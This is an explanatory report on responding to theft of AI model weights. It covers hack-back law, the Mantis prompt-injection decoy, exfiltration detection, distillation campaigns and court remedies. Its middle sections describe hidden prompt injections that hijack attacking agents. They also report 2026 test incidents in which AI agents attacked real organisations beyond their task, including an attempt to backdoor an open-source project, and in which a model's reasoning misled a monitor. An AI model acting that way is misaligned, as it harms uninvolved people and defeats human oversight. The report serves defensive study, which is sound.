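### What privateers had that contractors lack

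Xiao compares the programme with privateering, and some of the programme's American supporters make the same comparison approvingly. Congress can still grant letters of marque under the US Constitution, but it has granted none since the War of 1812. The leading European powers gave up privateering in 1856.

Under the old system, privateers' owners posted a bond, a safeguard the August programme imitates. A prize court also had to rule that a capture was lawful before the crew could sell the ship, and the captured ship's owner could object. The programme relies on officials' approval beforehand and provides no such hearing afterwards. The Wormhole case was closer to the old practice, because the lawyers held the seized cryptocurrency while judges considered who owned it.

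Privateers also carried a commission and were supposed to show their true flag before attacking, so the other side knew which government to blame. A contractor on a surveillance operation must try to stay undetected. That may help it collect information, but a foreign government that hasn't identified the company can't check its commission.

Privateers made their living from captured cargo, so they preferred merchant ships to warships that could fight back. A contractor paid by the number of operations would have a similar reason to choose easy criminal targets over difficult ones. Stolen weights would be a particularly bad prize because the contractor couldn't legally sell them.

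In *Partners or Provocateurs*, Seymour and Wales (2025) suggest a way to judge such schemes without comparing them to privateers. Both are former US officials who now work at a cyber insurer and a security company. They ask policymakers to start with the objective, such as adding to the government's capacity or disrupting an adversary's infrastructure, and then decide what companies may do, to whom and where, and settle the legal authority and liability.

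The August programme's possible objectives call for conflicting approaches. Secrecy helps if the aim is to collect information, but deterrence requires criminals to know that companies are attacking people like them and roughly what behaviour will prompt an attack. If the aim is disruption, the government has to plan and pay for repeated operations, because the booters returned within days. The memorandum sets detailed limits on what companies may do and to whom, but it does not specify who pays when an operation harms an innocent third party, a question Seymour and Wales had identified as unresolved a year earlier.

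## What changes when AI systems carry out the counterattack?

An AI system could begin a counterattack within seconds of an alarm, but the lab would still need to know whose machine it was entering and have permission to enter it. Automation also adds the risk that the system will attack people and companies that have nothing to do with its task, as AI agents did in tests during 2026. A few actions inside the lab's own network are the best candidates for automation.

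### Why defenders want to automate

In the hypothetical case, a thief who compressed the weights could finish the theft in about 17 minutes, perhaps before the company could get the right people on an emergency call.

AI attackers can do damage quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a malicious software package that one of the company's models published during a test. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it in that time.

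But AI-run intrusions aren't always fast. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, so a faster counterattack would not have helped them.

An AI lab may also be tempted to hack back because it may own one of the world's strongest hacking tools. Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos 5 model to selected security partners, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. A model like Mythos 5 might find a way into the rented server sooner than the security engineer could, and the lab could run it without the filters it applies to customers.

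### How Mantis works

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, the first worked-out design for an automated counterattack on AI attackers. Mantis uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them as if they came from its user.

Mantis sets up a decoy service with an obvious weakness, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. It waits until an attacking agent exploits the weakness, which is good evidence that the visitor is hostile. Then it adds a message to the decoy's reply, congratulating the agent on nearly succeeding and telling it what to do next. The message is invisible to a person viewing the reply on a screen. Pasquini and colleagues found that this kind of encouragement worked better than the usual command to ignore previous instructions.

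The defender can use the message in one of two ways. A "tarpit" sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names, and the agents in the study never tried to turn back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once, which raises the attacker's costs because many AI services charge by the amount of text they process. A "counterstrike" gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender remote control of the agent's machine.

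Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three attacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with some tests on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The agents attacked three practice machines, and the researchers repeated each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on six to ten of every ten attempts. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis stalled the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of runs. Most of Mantis's failures happened when an agent failed in its attack on the decoy and moved on to the real service.

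All three practice machines were deliberately chosen from those rated "very easy", because a quick break-in leaves a decoy little time to work. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without Mantis, so a successful defence there would have proved little. Agents have become much more capable since 2024, so the 95% figure may not apply to current ones.

A careful attacker could also get around Mantis by filtering out its known phrases, warning the agent about decoys, or running the agent in a sealed-off environment where remote control gains the defender almost nothing. Pasquini and colleagues argue that forcing attackers to take these precautions would still help, because attackers who have to supervise their agents can't attack as many targets.

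### Do newer agents fall for it?

AI security agents were still easy to hijack a year later. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that all 14 variants of prompt injection tested against AI-powered security tools succeeded.

By November 2026, Mantis's lead author was looking for methods that don't depend on prompt injection. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions. Their decoys offer an agent something useful, such as a set of passwords, but first require it to name its model or write a short document. The two decoys that collected both a name and a writing sample each identified the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of runs. When the researchers told agents to lie about their identity, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, but their writing style still identified the model 77% of the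 time.

This helps only partly with attribution, because it identifies the software behind an attack, and thousands of unrelated people may use the same software. A defender who learns that an attack used a Chinese model still knows very little about whether the attacker is Chinese, since non-Chinese companies such as Hugging Face also use Chinese models.

Attackers are adapting to decoys too. *Rouxii* (2026) describes attacking agents designed to recognise deception. Pasquini and colleagues report that the agent correctly identified publicly available decoys 97% of the time when given a list of clues, compared with 19% without it. It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders are ahead, since, as *Optional Traps* (2026) points out, few studies compare a defence that uses deception with an otherwise identical one that does not.

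### The version that reaches out

Mantis's two endings differ greatly in law. The tarpit stays on the defender's machine and wastes the intruder's time, so it is close to an ordinary decoy. However, if the intruder is using somebody else's AI account, the tarpit would run up that person's bill.

Mantis's counterstrike enters another computer. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues say that techniques like it can be considered a form of hacking back and are therefore not generally applicable. A company might argue that the attacker's own agent gave it access. But Mantis then runs a test command on the other machine to check the connection and would alert a human defender only afterwards, so the company would already have been inside that machine before anyone could object.

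If an AI agent were stealing a lab's weights, the lab might hide a message telling the agent to delete the 300 gigabytes from the rented server. The lab would never log in to the server, but it would still have sent an instruction intended to destroy data on a machine it doesn't control, which looks like the CFAA's damage offence.

| Automatic response | Where it takes effect | Likely position under US federal law |
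|---|---|---|
| Block the outgoing connection | The lab's network | Lawful |
| Tarpit | The lab's decoy | Probably lawful |
| Hidden message telling the agent to delete the stolen file | The rented server | Probably unlawful |
| Counterstrike | Whichever machine runs the agent | Unlawful without permission or government authority |

The machine running an attacking AI agent may belong to a bystander. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from a cloud customer's application, so a counterattack would have given Hugging Face control of part of that customer's system.

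A company is unlikely to shift the blame by using an AI agent to hack back. In a preliminary ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, cited by Mondaq, a federal appeals court attributed an agent's "access" under the CFAA to the agent's user rather than its developer. The court left open whether a developer with more control might be responsible. A lab that used its own model to hack back would be both user and developer.

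### Picking the wrong target

An agent told to pursue a thief would have to decide which machines are the thief's. In 2026, agents made serious mistakes of this kind during tests in which developers asked them to break into fictional companies.

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

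At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty test environment. In September it withdrew much of that explanation and added a fourth incident. It found that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. Even the research model that stopped may have done so by luck, because it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points.

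The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. The institute found no evidence of harm. The agent chose its targets because of coincidental matches, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A project's name matched a keyword in the exercise, and a second developer's email domain matched a record the agent had seen.

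These tests are imperfect evidence about counterattacks. The models had instructions to attack something, there were signs that their surroundings were fictional, and they ran without the usual filters. An agent sent after a real thief would be told that its target was real. But it would also follow matching names, addresses and records from one machine to the next, and a coincidence could lead it to a stranger in the same way.

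### Going beyond orders

A lab could tell its agent exactly what it may attack. The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this helps but isn't enough. The researchers recreated the incident in a simulation and edited the notes that the model used to continue its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, although when asked separately, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person.

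An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction was in the model's notes, whereas an operator would normally put it in the original orders, where it might have more effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. The low rates are encouraging, but some of the newer Anthropic models often suspected they were taking a safety test, which may have improved their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said the results it was seeing were fabricated.

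Some models stopped mostly because an attack would be harmful or outside their task, but Mythos 5 stopped mostly because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might therefore have gone further.

### When automated systems meet

An AI agent that hacks back has to read text the thief controls, so it is vulnerable to the same prompt injection that works against AI attackers. A thief could defend the rented server with something like Mantis. If the lab's agent broke in and read the files there, a hidden message might redirect it to attack a hospital or to send the thief more data from inside the lab.

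Automated systems have already made each other's mistakes worse. One of the 15 computers that ran Mythos 5's malicious package was a security company's scanner, which automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. The model used login details from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. The model had not chosen the company as a target, and Anthropic reports that it mistook the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

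Two AI systems that each treat the other's response as a new attack could escalate quickly. At one strike every ten seconds between them, they would launch 360 strikes in an hour. UK AISI took about an hour after its first alert to shut down all of its test runs, even though they were on its own machines. Its agents also found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so an agent's actions may continue to have effects after it is stopped.

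### What would a person have to approve?

The August programme requires officials to approve each operation in writing, but an agent may take hundreds of actions after that. Mondaq warns that an agent could exceed the approved targets, methods, duration or effects. Approval does little to limit the agent if it leaves those four things open. An instruction to "recover our weights" would let the agent choose them all. "Copy the login records from this server before 4 a.m. and change nothing" would restrict it far more, and the agent would need new approval to access a second server.

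The person approving the plan also needs to see the evidence itself, because an agent's account of it can mislead. Anthropic found that an AI monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. A tired engineer reading a confident summary at night could make the same mistake.

Limits are more reliable if the agent can't override them. A lab could configure its network to let the agent reach only the approved address and to cut the connection automatically when the approval expires. But these limits don't give a private company the right to enter the server at that address.

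### What labs allow their models to do

The labs' published policies generally rule out hacking back. In late 2025, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, and OpenAI's prohibited breaching or compromising another person's system. Neither policy made an exception for victims of theft.

Models and filters enforce such rules unevenly. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues could not use most of the strongest commercial models as test attackers because of restrictions on hacking requests. They got access to Claude Opus 5 through a programme for vetted security users. Filters can be effective when they are on. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. But filters can block legitimate investigators too, as Hugging Face discovered.

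These rules mainly restrain customers. A lab that wants to use its own model against a thief can switch off its filters, and the people deciding whether to do so would be the victims of the theft. It would make sense for a lab to decide beforehand whether to allow this, and to require approval from somebody outside the team responding to the theft.

### The case for a narrow automatic response

Human judgement isn't always safer than an automated response. An engineer who has just watched an attacker steal 300 gigabytes of data may be angry, exhausted and short of information. An automated response that colleagues designed and tested months earlier could be more restrained than one she improvised.

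Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior tested a system built on this idea in *PocketAgents* (2026). An AI agent examines network activity and can request only actions from a list written in advance. Separate software rejects any request that doesn't fit the required format. In 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware gang, 13 ended with a network block that contained the attack. The software rejected the agent's report in four others, and in one the agent recommended no action. The five failures left the network without the block but harmed no outsider.

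If the lab automatically blocked the transfer ten seconds after the alarm, it would lose about 1.25 more gigabytes at the faster transfer speed. If a person took 20 minutes to block it, the lab would lose another 150 gigabytes. A mistaken block also does little harm. If nine out of ten alarms were false, an automatic block would interrupt nine legitimate transfers for every theft it stopped, which would be a nuisance. With the same alarms, an automatic counterstrike could break into nine innocent people's computers for every theft it answered.

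Advance approval is much less useful outside the lab's network, because nobody can list the right servers before the thief has chosen them. A hosting company could agree beforehand to freeze a customer's machine if the lab sends a verified automatic request, which would let the lab respond quickly without breaking in. But the thief chooses the hosting company and will probably avoid any that has signed such an agreement.

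## What can a company do within its own systems?

A company can make the model weights on its own machines slow to copy, unreadable to a thief and recognisable if they turn up elsewhere. In the invented case, these measures would have helped the lab more than anything it could do to the rented server, but only if it had set them up before the theft. They do little against distillation, because a rival can distil a model from the answers the lab sells, without access to the weights.

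### Capping what can leave

Model weights are large files, so a lab can make them harder to steal by keeping them in a closed part of its network and limiting how much data can leave each day. A thief must then either take the weights out slowly or exceed the limit and set off an alarm. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced such limits, among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state. It called the limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its network would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed.

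If the lab in the invented case had allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, the intruder would have needed a month to take 300 gigabytes. Compression weakens this defence. If the intruder could shrink the whole model to 20 gigabytes, the most extreme estimate given earlier, the theft would take two days.

The lab can't cap outgoing data at zero on machines that answer customers, and a large service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold the weights from those that assemble the final reply. The machines with the weights then send only text, which takes up little space, so the lab can cap them tightly even if customers also receive images. Brown and colleagues warn that the workload of these machines varies widely, which could help a thief hide the theft in ordinary peaks.

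### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a machine that runs the model could send the weights out hidden in the model's answers. For example, the thief's software might choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The text would read normally, and the traffic would stay under the cap.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers for hidden data on a second, isolated server. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so a second server with the same model and seed should pick nearly the same tokens. Software that picks tokens to carry hidden data will pick different ones. Servers working normally also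 disagree occasionally, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the method estimates how likely each difference is to be innocent. Checking an answer is faster than writing it, since the second server can process the finished text all at once.

In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the data a thief could hide undetected to under 0.5%. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A thief who first compressed the lab's file to an eighth of its size would still need about 25 days.

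The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, while its introduction gives 0.01%. A lab making a million checks a day could get almost 10,000 false alarms under the abstract's figure, but about 100 at 0.01%. The second server also needs its own copy of the weights, so the lab has one more machine to protect.

Repeated checking also creates a statistical problem, because a test that is wrong only once in 1,000 times will still raise false alarms if the lab runs it after every answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) avoids this with a method that works like a series of bets. The lab starts with an imaginary dollar and bets, at fair odds or worse, that the server is cheating. If the server is honest, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the betting continues. The lab can therefore check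 as often as it likes and raise the alarm if the dollar reaches $1,000.

Across four models, this method quickly caught attackers who ignored the seed. Attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token sometimes escaped detection for at least 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, an attacker would need about 270 trillion tokens to steal one terabyte of weights, which makes bulk theft this way impractical. But an attacker could steal a 256-bit encryption key in only about 8,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

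### Keys and second signatures

If a lab keeps its weights encrypted, a stolen file is useless without the small key that decrypts it. The lab should store that key in a separate system that releases it only to approved machines.

Encrypted model weights still have to be decrypted while the model runs. Some processors can do this inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot inspect. Brown and colleagues consider this promising, but not every server that runs models has the feature, and it has other limitations. An intruder who takes over the approved software may not need the key, because the software is already using it.

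Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to the weights, so a thief who steals one engineer's password still needs a second person's approval. The rule should also apply to raising the traffic cap or releasing the encryption key, or the thief will target those instead. The rule fails if two insiders work together, a tired colleague approves requests without reading them, or a software flaw lets an intruder bypass the approval system. Anthropic's security standard at the time explicitly left out sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state.

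### Decoys and beacons

A lab can place a fake weights file beside the real one and give it a tempting name. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so any attempt is a strong warning. If the decoy is as large as the real model, a thief may also spend hours copying random numbers. Decoys don't help against an insider who knows which file is real, and the lab has to exclude its own backup software from the alarm.

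Beacons work better in documents than in weights. A beacon in a document can fetch an image from the lab's server when someone opens the document, which reveals the reader's internet address. A weights file is mostly a long list of numbers, and the safer file formats don't let it run any code. The lab could put a beacon in the instructions stored next to the weights, but a careful thief will open the files on a computer with no internet connection, so the lack of a signal isn't evidence that nobody is using the weights.

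### Proving that a model is a stolen copy

The watermark and secret passphrase described earlier are both fingerprints, features that let a lab recognise its own model. A fingerprint is stronger evidence the less likely an unrelated model is to match it by chance. Suppose the lab trains its model to give odd answers to ten secret questions, and an unrelated model would give each odd answer one time in 1,000. An unrelated model would then have about a one in four trillion chance of giving five or more of the ten, assuming the answers are independent. The lab would therefore still have convincing proof if the thief erased half of the fingerprint through further training.

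The lab must also prove that it chose the questions before the theft, because anyone who searches long enough can find ten strange answers that two models happen to share. It can do this by depositing a sealed list with a notary or by publishing a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits the lab to the list without revealing it.

If the suspect publishes its weights, the lab can compare them directly with its own. Separately trained models start from different random values, so their weights shouldn't match even if their answers are similar. A thief can reorder parts of the network without changing what it does, but a careful comparison can allow for that.

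### The first few hours

In the invented case, the lab should first cut the connection. The security engineer should block every route out of the area that holds the weights, since the intruder may have a second one ready. She should disconnect the sending machine from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may contain the intruder's programs and passwords, which would be lost if the machine lost power.

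The team then preserves the evidence by copying the machine's memory and disk and saving the traffic logs before newer entries overwrite them. It works only on the copies. Somebody should also write down who did what and when, because investigators will later have to distinguish the intruder's actions from the lab's.

The lab then changes its passwords and access keys from a computer the intruder has never reached, and it can't wait for the full investigation to do this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one criminal who went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another who used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Some intruders also register their own devices with the victim's accounts, which can let them back in after the passwords change,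 so the lab has to remove those devices too.

Changing the encryption key for the weights protects only the lab's copy, because the stolen copy still opens with the old key. The team needs to find out whether the old key leaked, and should destroy it once nothing depends on it. The team could also alter the stored weights, as in the defence that Brown and colleagues tested, so that anything stolen later won't work with the 300 gigabytes already taken.

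To find out how much the thief took, the team should first check whether the 300 gigabytes are 30% of the original file. If the thief compressed the model before sending it, 300 gigabytes would be more than enough to hold all of it. The team should also search logs from other machines and earlier weeks, because the transfer the engineer noticed might be the last of several. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who uses 10,000 servers, each leaking one ten-thousandth of the weights.

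The lab should warn people before it has complete answers. The hosting company can still preserve the server's disk, and customers can replace exposed access keys. Other labs may use the same vulnerable software. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the authorities need to know even before the lab is sure whether the thief has a working copy.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

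None of this would have helped with the campaigns that AI labs reported in 2026. The accused companies used Claude much as a customer would, though often through false identities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month. According to Lawfare, one campaign against Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries.

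In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) puts the number of fraudulent accounts at almost 25,000, while *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts it at more than 25,000. In its September report, Anthropic raised the count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

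| Company accused by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
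| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the letter fell within the overlap, about 122 million would remain for the eight weeks after 5 June. Either the campaign sped up around the time of the letter, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

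The companies mostly wanted the reasoning Claude writes out before an answer, because it is good material for training another model. Alibaba allegedly added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out this reasoning and used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, then showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period.

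Few of the accused companies have replied publicly. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's commerce ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In that article, Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude.

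After US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some credited Moonshot's own innovations. Anthropic's later account is much more detailed, but it rests on logs that outsiders can't examine, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. The logs may well prove that a company collected Claude's answers, but it is harder to show how much those answers improved the company's model.

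### Finding the accounts

A distiller's account can look ordinary on its own. The figures in the June letter average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of variations on the same prompt. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched MiniMax's activity to the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

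The September report gives no error rate for these methods, and even a low rate could affect many honest customers. Suppose a lab has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and about 50,000 honest users, so more than two-thirds of those flagged would be innocent. A lab could reasonably ask everyone flagged for more information, but banning them all would be a mistake.

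Anthropic sometimes takes the milder step of asking for proof of identity when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country. It can then ban those who don't provide proof. Honest users who come under suspicion also have to hand over personal documents, which some may be unable or unwilling to do.

### Do banned operators just come back?

Uren argues that distillation is a by-product of a larger grey market. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China also want American models, and resellers offer them access at 70–90% below the official price. The resellers keep prices low partly by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people, and selling records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. They forge documents to pass identity checks. If that fails, they recruit people in poor countries to complete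 the checks in person.

Anthropic's evidence largely supports Uren. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic also shut out a platform that gave Claude to biology researchers in unsupported countries, but the operator was back within days.

Replacing accounts is also cheap. If a new one costs $10, the 25,000 accounts in the June letter would cost $250,000. If better detection let Anthropic ban each account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would need 288,000 accounts and cost about $2.9 million. That would deter a student but probably not a company of Alibaba's size.

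But stronger safeguards have had some effect. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, because they thought the protections there were weaker. Safeguards at one lab can push the problem to another, so labs have good reason to share what they detect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to do so, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026).

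### Withholding the reasoning

A lab can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude, for example, now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing all of it. Distillers have found ways around this, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

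Anthropic responded by preventing new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to Claude's reasoning. This places a modest burden on honest users. Developers can't see exactly why the model made a mistake, and may have to redesign software that edits old messages to save space. But they at least know about the restriction and can plan around it.

### When does spoiling an answer become retaliation?

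In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American labs to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. A lab could do this by giving shorter answers, adding a statistical pattern that would show up in any model trained on them, or inserting mistakes.

Altering an answer isn't hacking back, because the lab changes only what its own model produces and enters nobody else's computer. The case for calling it defence is strongest when the lab only withholds information, as a shop is free to do when it suspects a customer of copying its recipes. Deliberate mistakes are harder to call defence, because they are meant to cause harm after the answer has left the lab. The worst example would be code with a hidden security flaw. If it damaged the machine that ran it, the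 lab might face a claim under the CFAA's damage offence, which doesn't require breaking into a computer.

Deliberate mistakes may not work well either. Zhipu allegedly scored and filtered its training data, and a distiller can test code automatically before using it, so it would probably discard obvious errors. The remaining errors would be hard to notice, and just as hard for an honest user whose account the lab had wrongly flagged. That user would know something was wrong if the lab refused to answer, but might unknowingly use a subtly false answer in a company's accounts or a patient's treatment plan.

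Even a correctly identified account may have innocent people behind it. Resellers mix distillation requests with other customers' requests, and the people whose questions Moonshot allegedly forwarded believed they were using Kimi. If Anthropic had deliberately put mistakes in its answers to those 300,000 requests, Moonshot's customers would have received the mistakes first.

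## What can courts, police and regulators do for the victim?

Courts and police can lawfully do most of what the security engineer wants, but rarely within the few hours when acting could still undo a theft of weights. A judge can order a hosting company to disconnect a server, and the police can find out who paid for it. When the server is in another country, both usually need that country's help. Reporting rules mainly help other potential victims, and the two American state laws on advanced AI don't cover a theft of weights unless somebody gets hurt.

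### Suing a thief without a name

A company can sue before it knows who stole from it. In a US federal court, it files a complaint against "John Does", describes what they did and asks for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant this without hearing the other side if the company would otherwise suffer immediate harm that money couldn't repair. The company's lawyer must also explain why the defendants shouldn't be notified beforehand. Judges often keep such cases secret until the order takes effect, so that the thieves can't act before then.

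The order works mostly through third parties. For example, it can make the registry that manages .com addresses hand over a domain, or make a hosting company disconnect a server and keep its disk. It normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it, so the victim has to ask for a longer-lasting injunction. The victim usually also has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. Meanwhile, it can subpoena login and payment records to replace the John Does with real names. If nobody appears to defend the case, the victim can win by default.

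Microsoft used this procedure in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' access keys that had leaked online, used them to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and resold the access with instructions for getting around the safeguards. Buyers made fake intimate images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a court in Virginia, which let it seize a website central to the operation.

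The seizure also frightened the group. Some members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Most of this account comes from Microsoft, but it suggests that a lawsuit can do more than take down a website. The process was slow, though, as Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024 and sued about five months later. Microsoft could wait because the group had stolen access, which could be cut off by cancelling the keys, but a company has no similar way to disable a stolen copy of its model weights.

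The lab in the invented case would have a harder time. An American judge has no direct power over a hosting company that does no business in the United States, and a thief who receives the file at a bare internet address doesn't need a domain that a registry could seize. The lab could go to a court in the server's own country. English judges, for example, can issue orders against "persons unknown" and make an innocent company reveal which customer was involved in wrongdoing.

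A judge can hear an urgent application the same day, but the lab first needs local lawyers and evidence. In the Wormhole case, the High Court made its order five days after friendly hackers had shown how to recover the cryptocurrency. Within five days, even the careless thief assumed earlier would almost certainly have copied the weights elsewhere.

### When a court order hits bystanders

An operation approved by a judge can still harm innocent people. In June 2014 Microsoft acted against two families of malware whose operators used No-IP, a Nevada company that provides web addresses for computers whose internet addresses keep changing. People also use the service to reach their security cameras or home servers. A federal court let Microsoft take control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains without first hearing from the company.

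Microsoft intended to block more than 18,000 malicious addresses and let all other traffic through. But the filtering failed, and No-IP said millions of legitimate users lost service. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. In a settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP complained that Microsoft could simply have asked it to remove the malicious addresses.

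The judge had only Microsoft's description of how the filter would work. Keeping the request secret stops thieves from escaping, but it also meant that No-IP, the company best placed to spot the problem, wasn't heard. Still, No-IP knew at once who had taken its domains and which court to complain to. If a company secretly wiped a server, the server's owner wouldn't know who had done it or where to complain.

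### The case of Linwei Ding

Trade-secret law is the closest fit for stolen weights. It covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Weights that a lab keeps behind access controls should qualify. The best-known AI case so far concerned technology for training models rather than the models themselves.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* recounts that he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, more than 1,000 of them according to the later indictment. Prosecutors said he had copied the contents into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he talked to one Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, then founded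 another. While he was in China, an intern used his badge to make him appear to be in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The indictment indicates that Google didn't question him about the uploads until December 2023, more than 18 months after they began.

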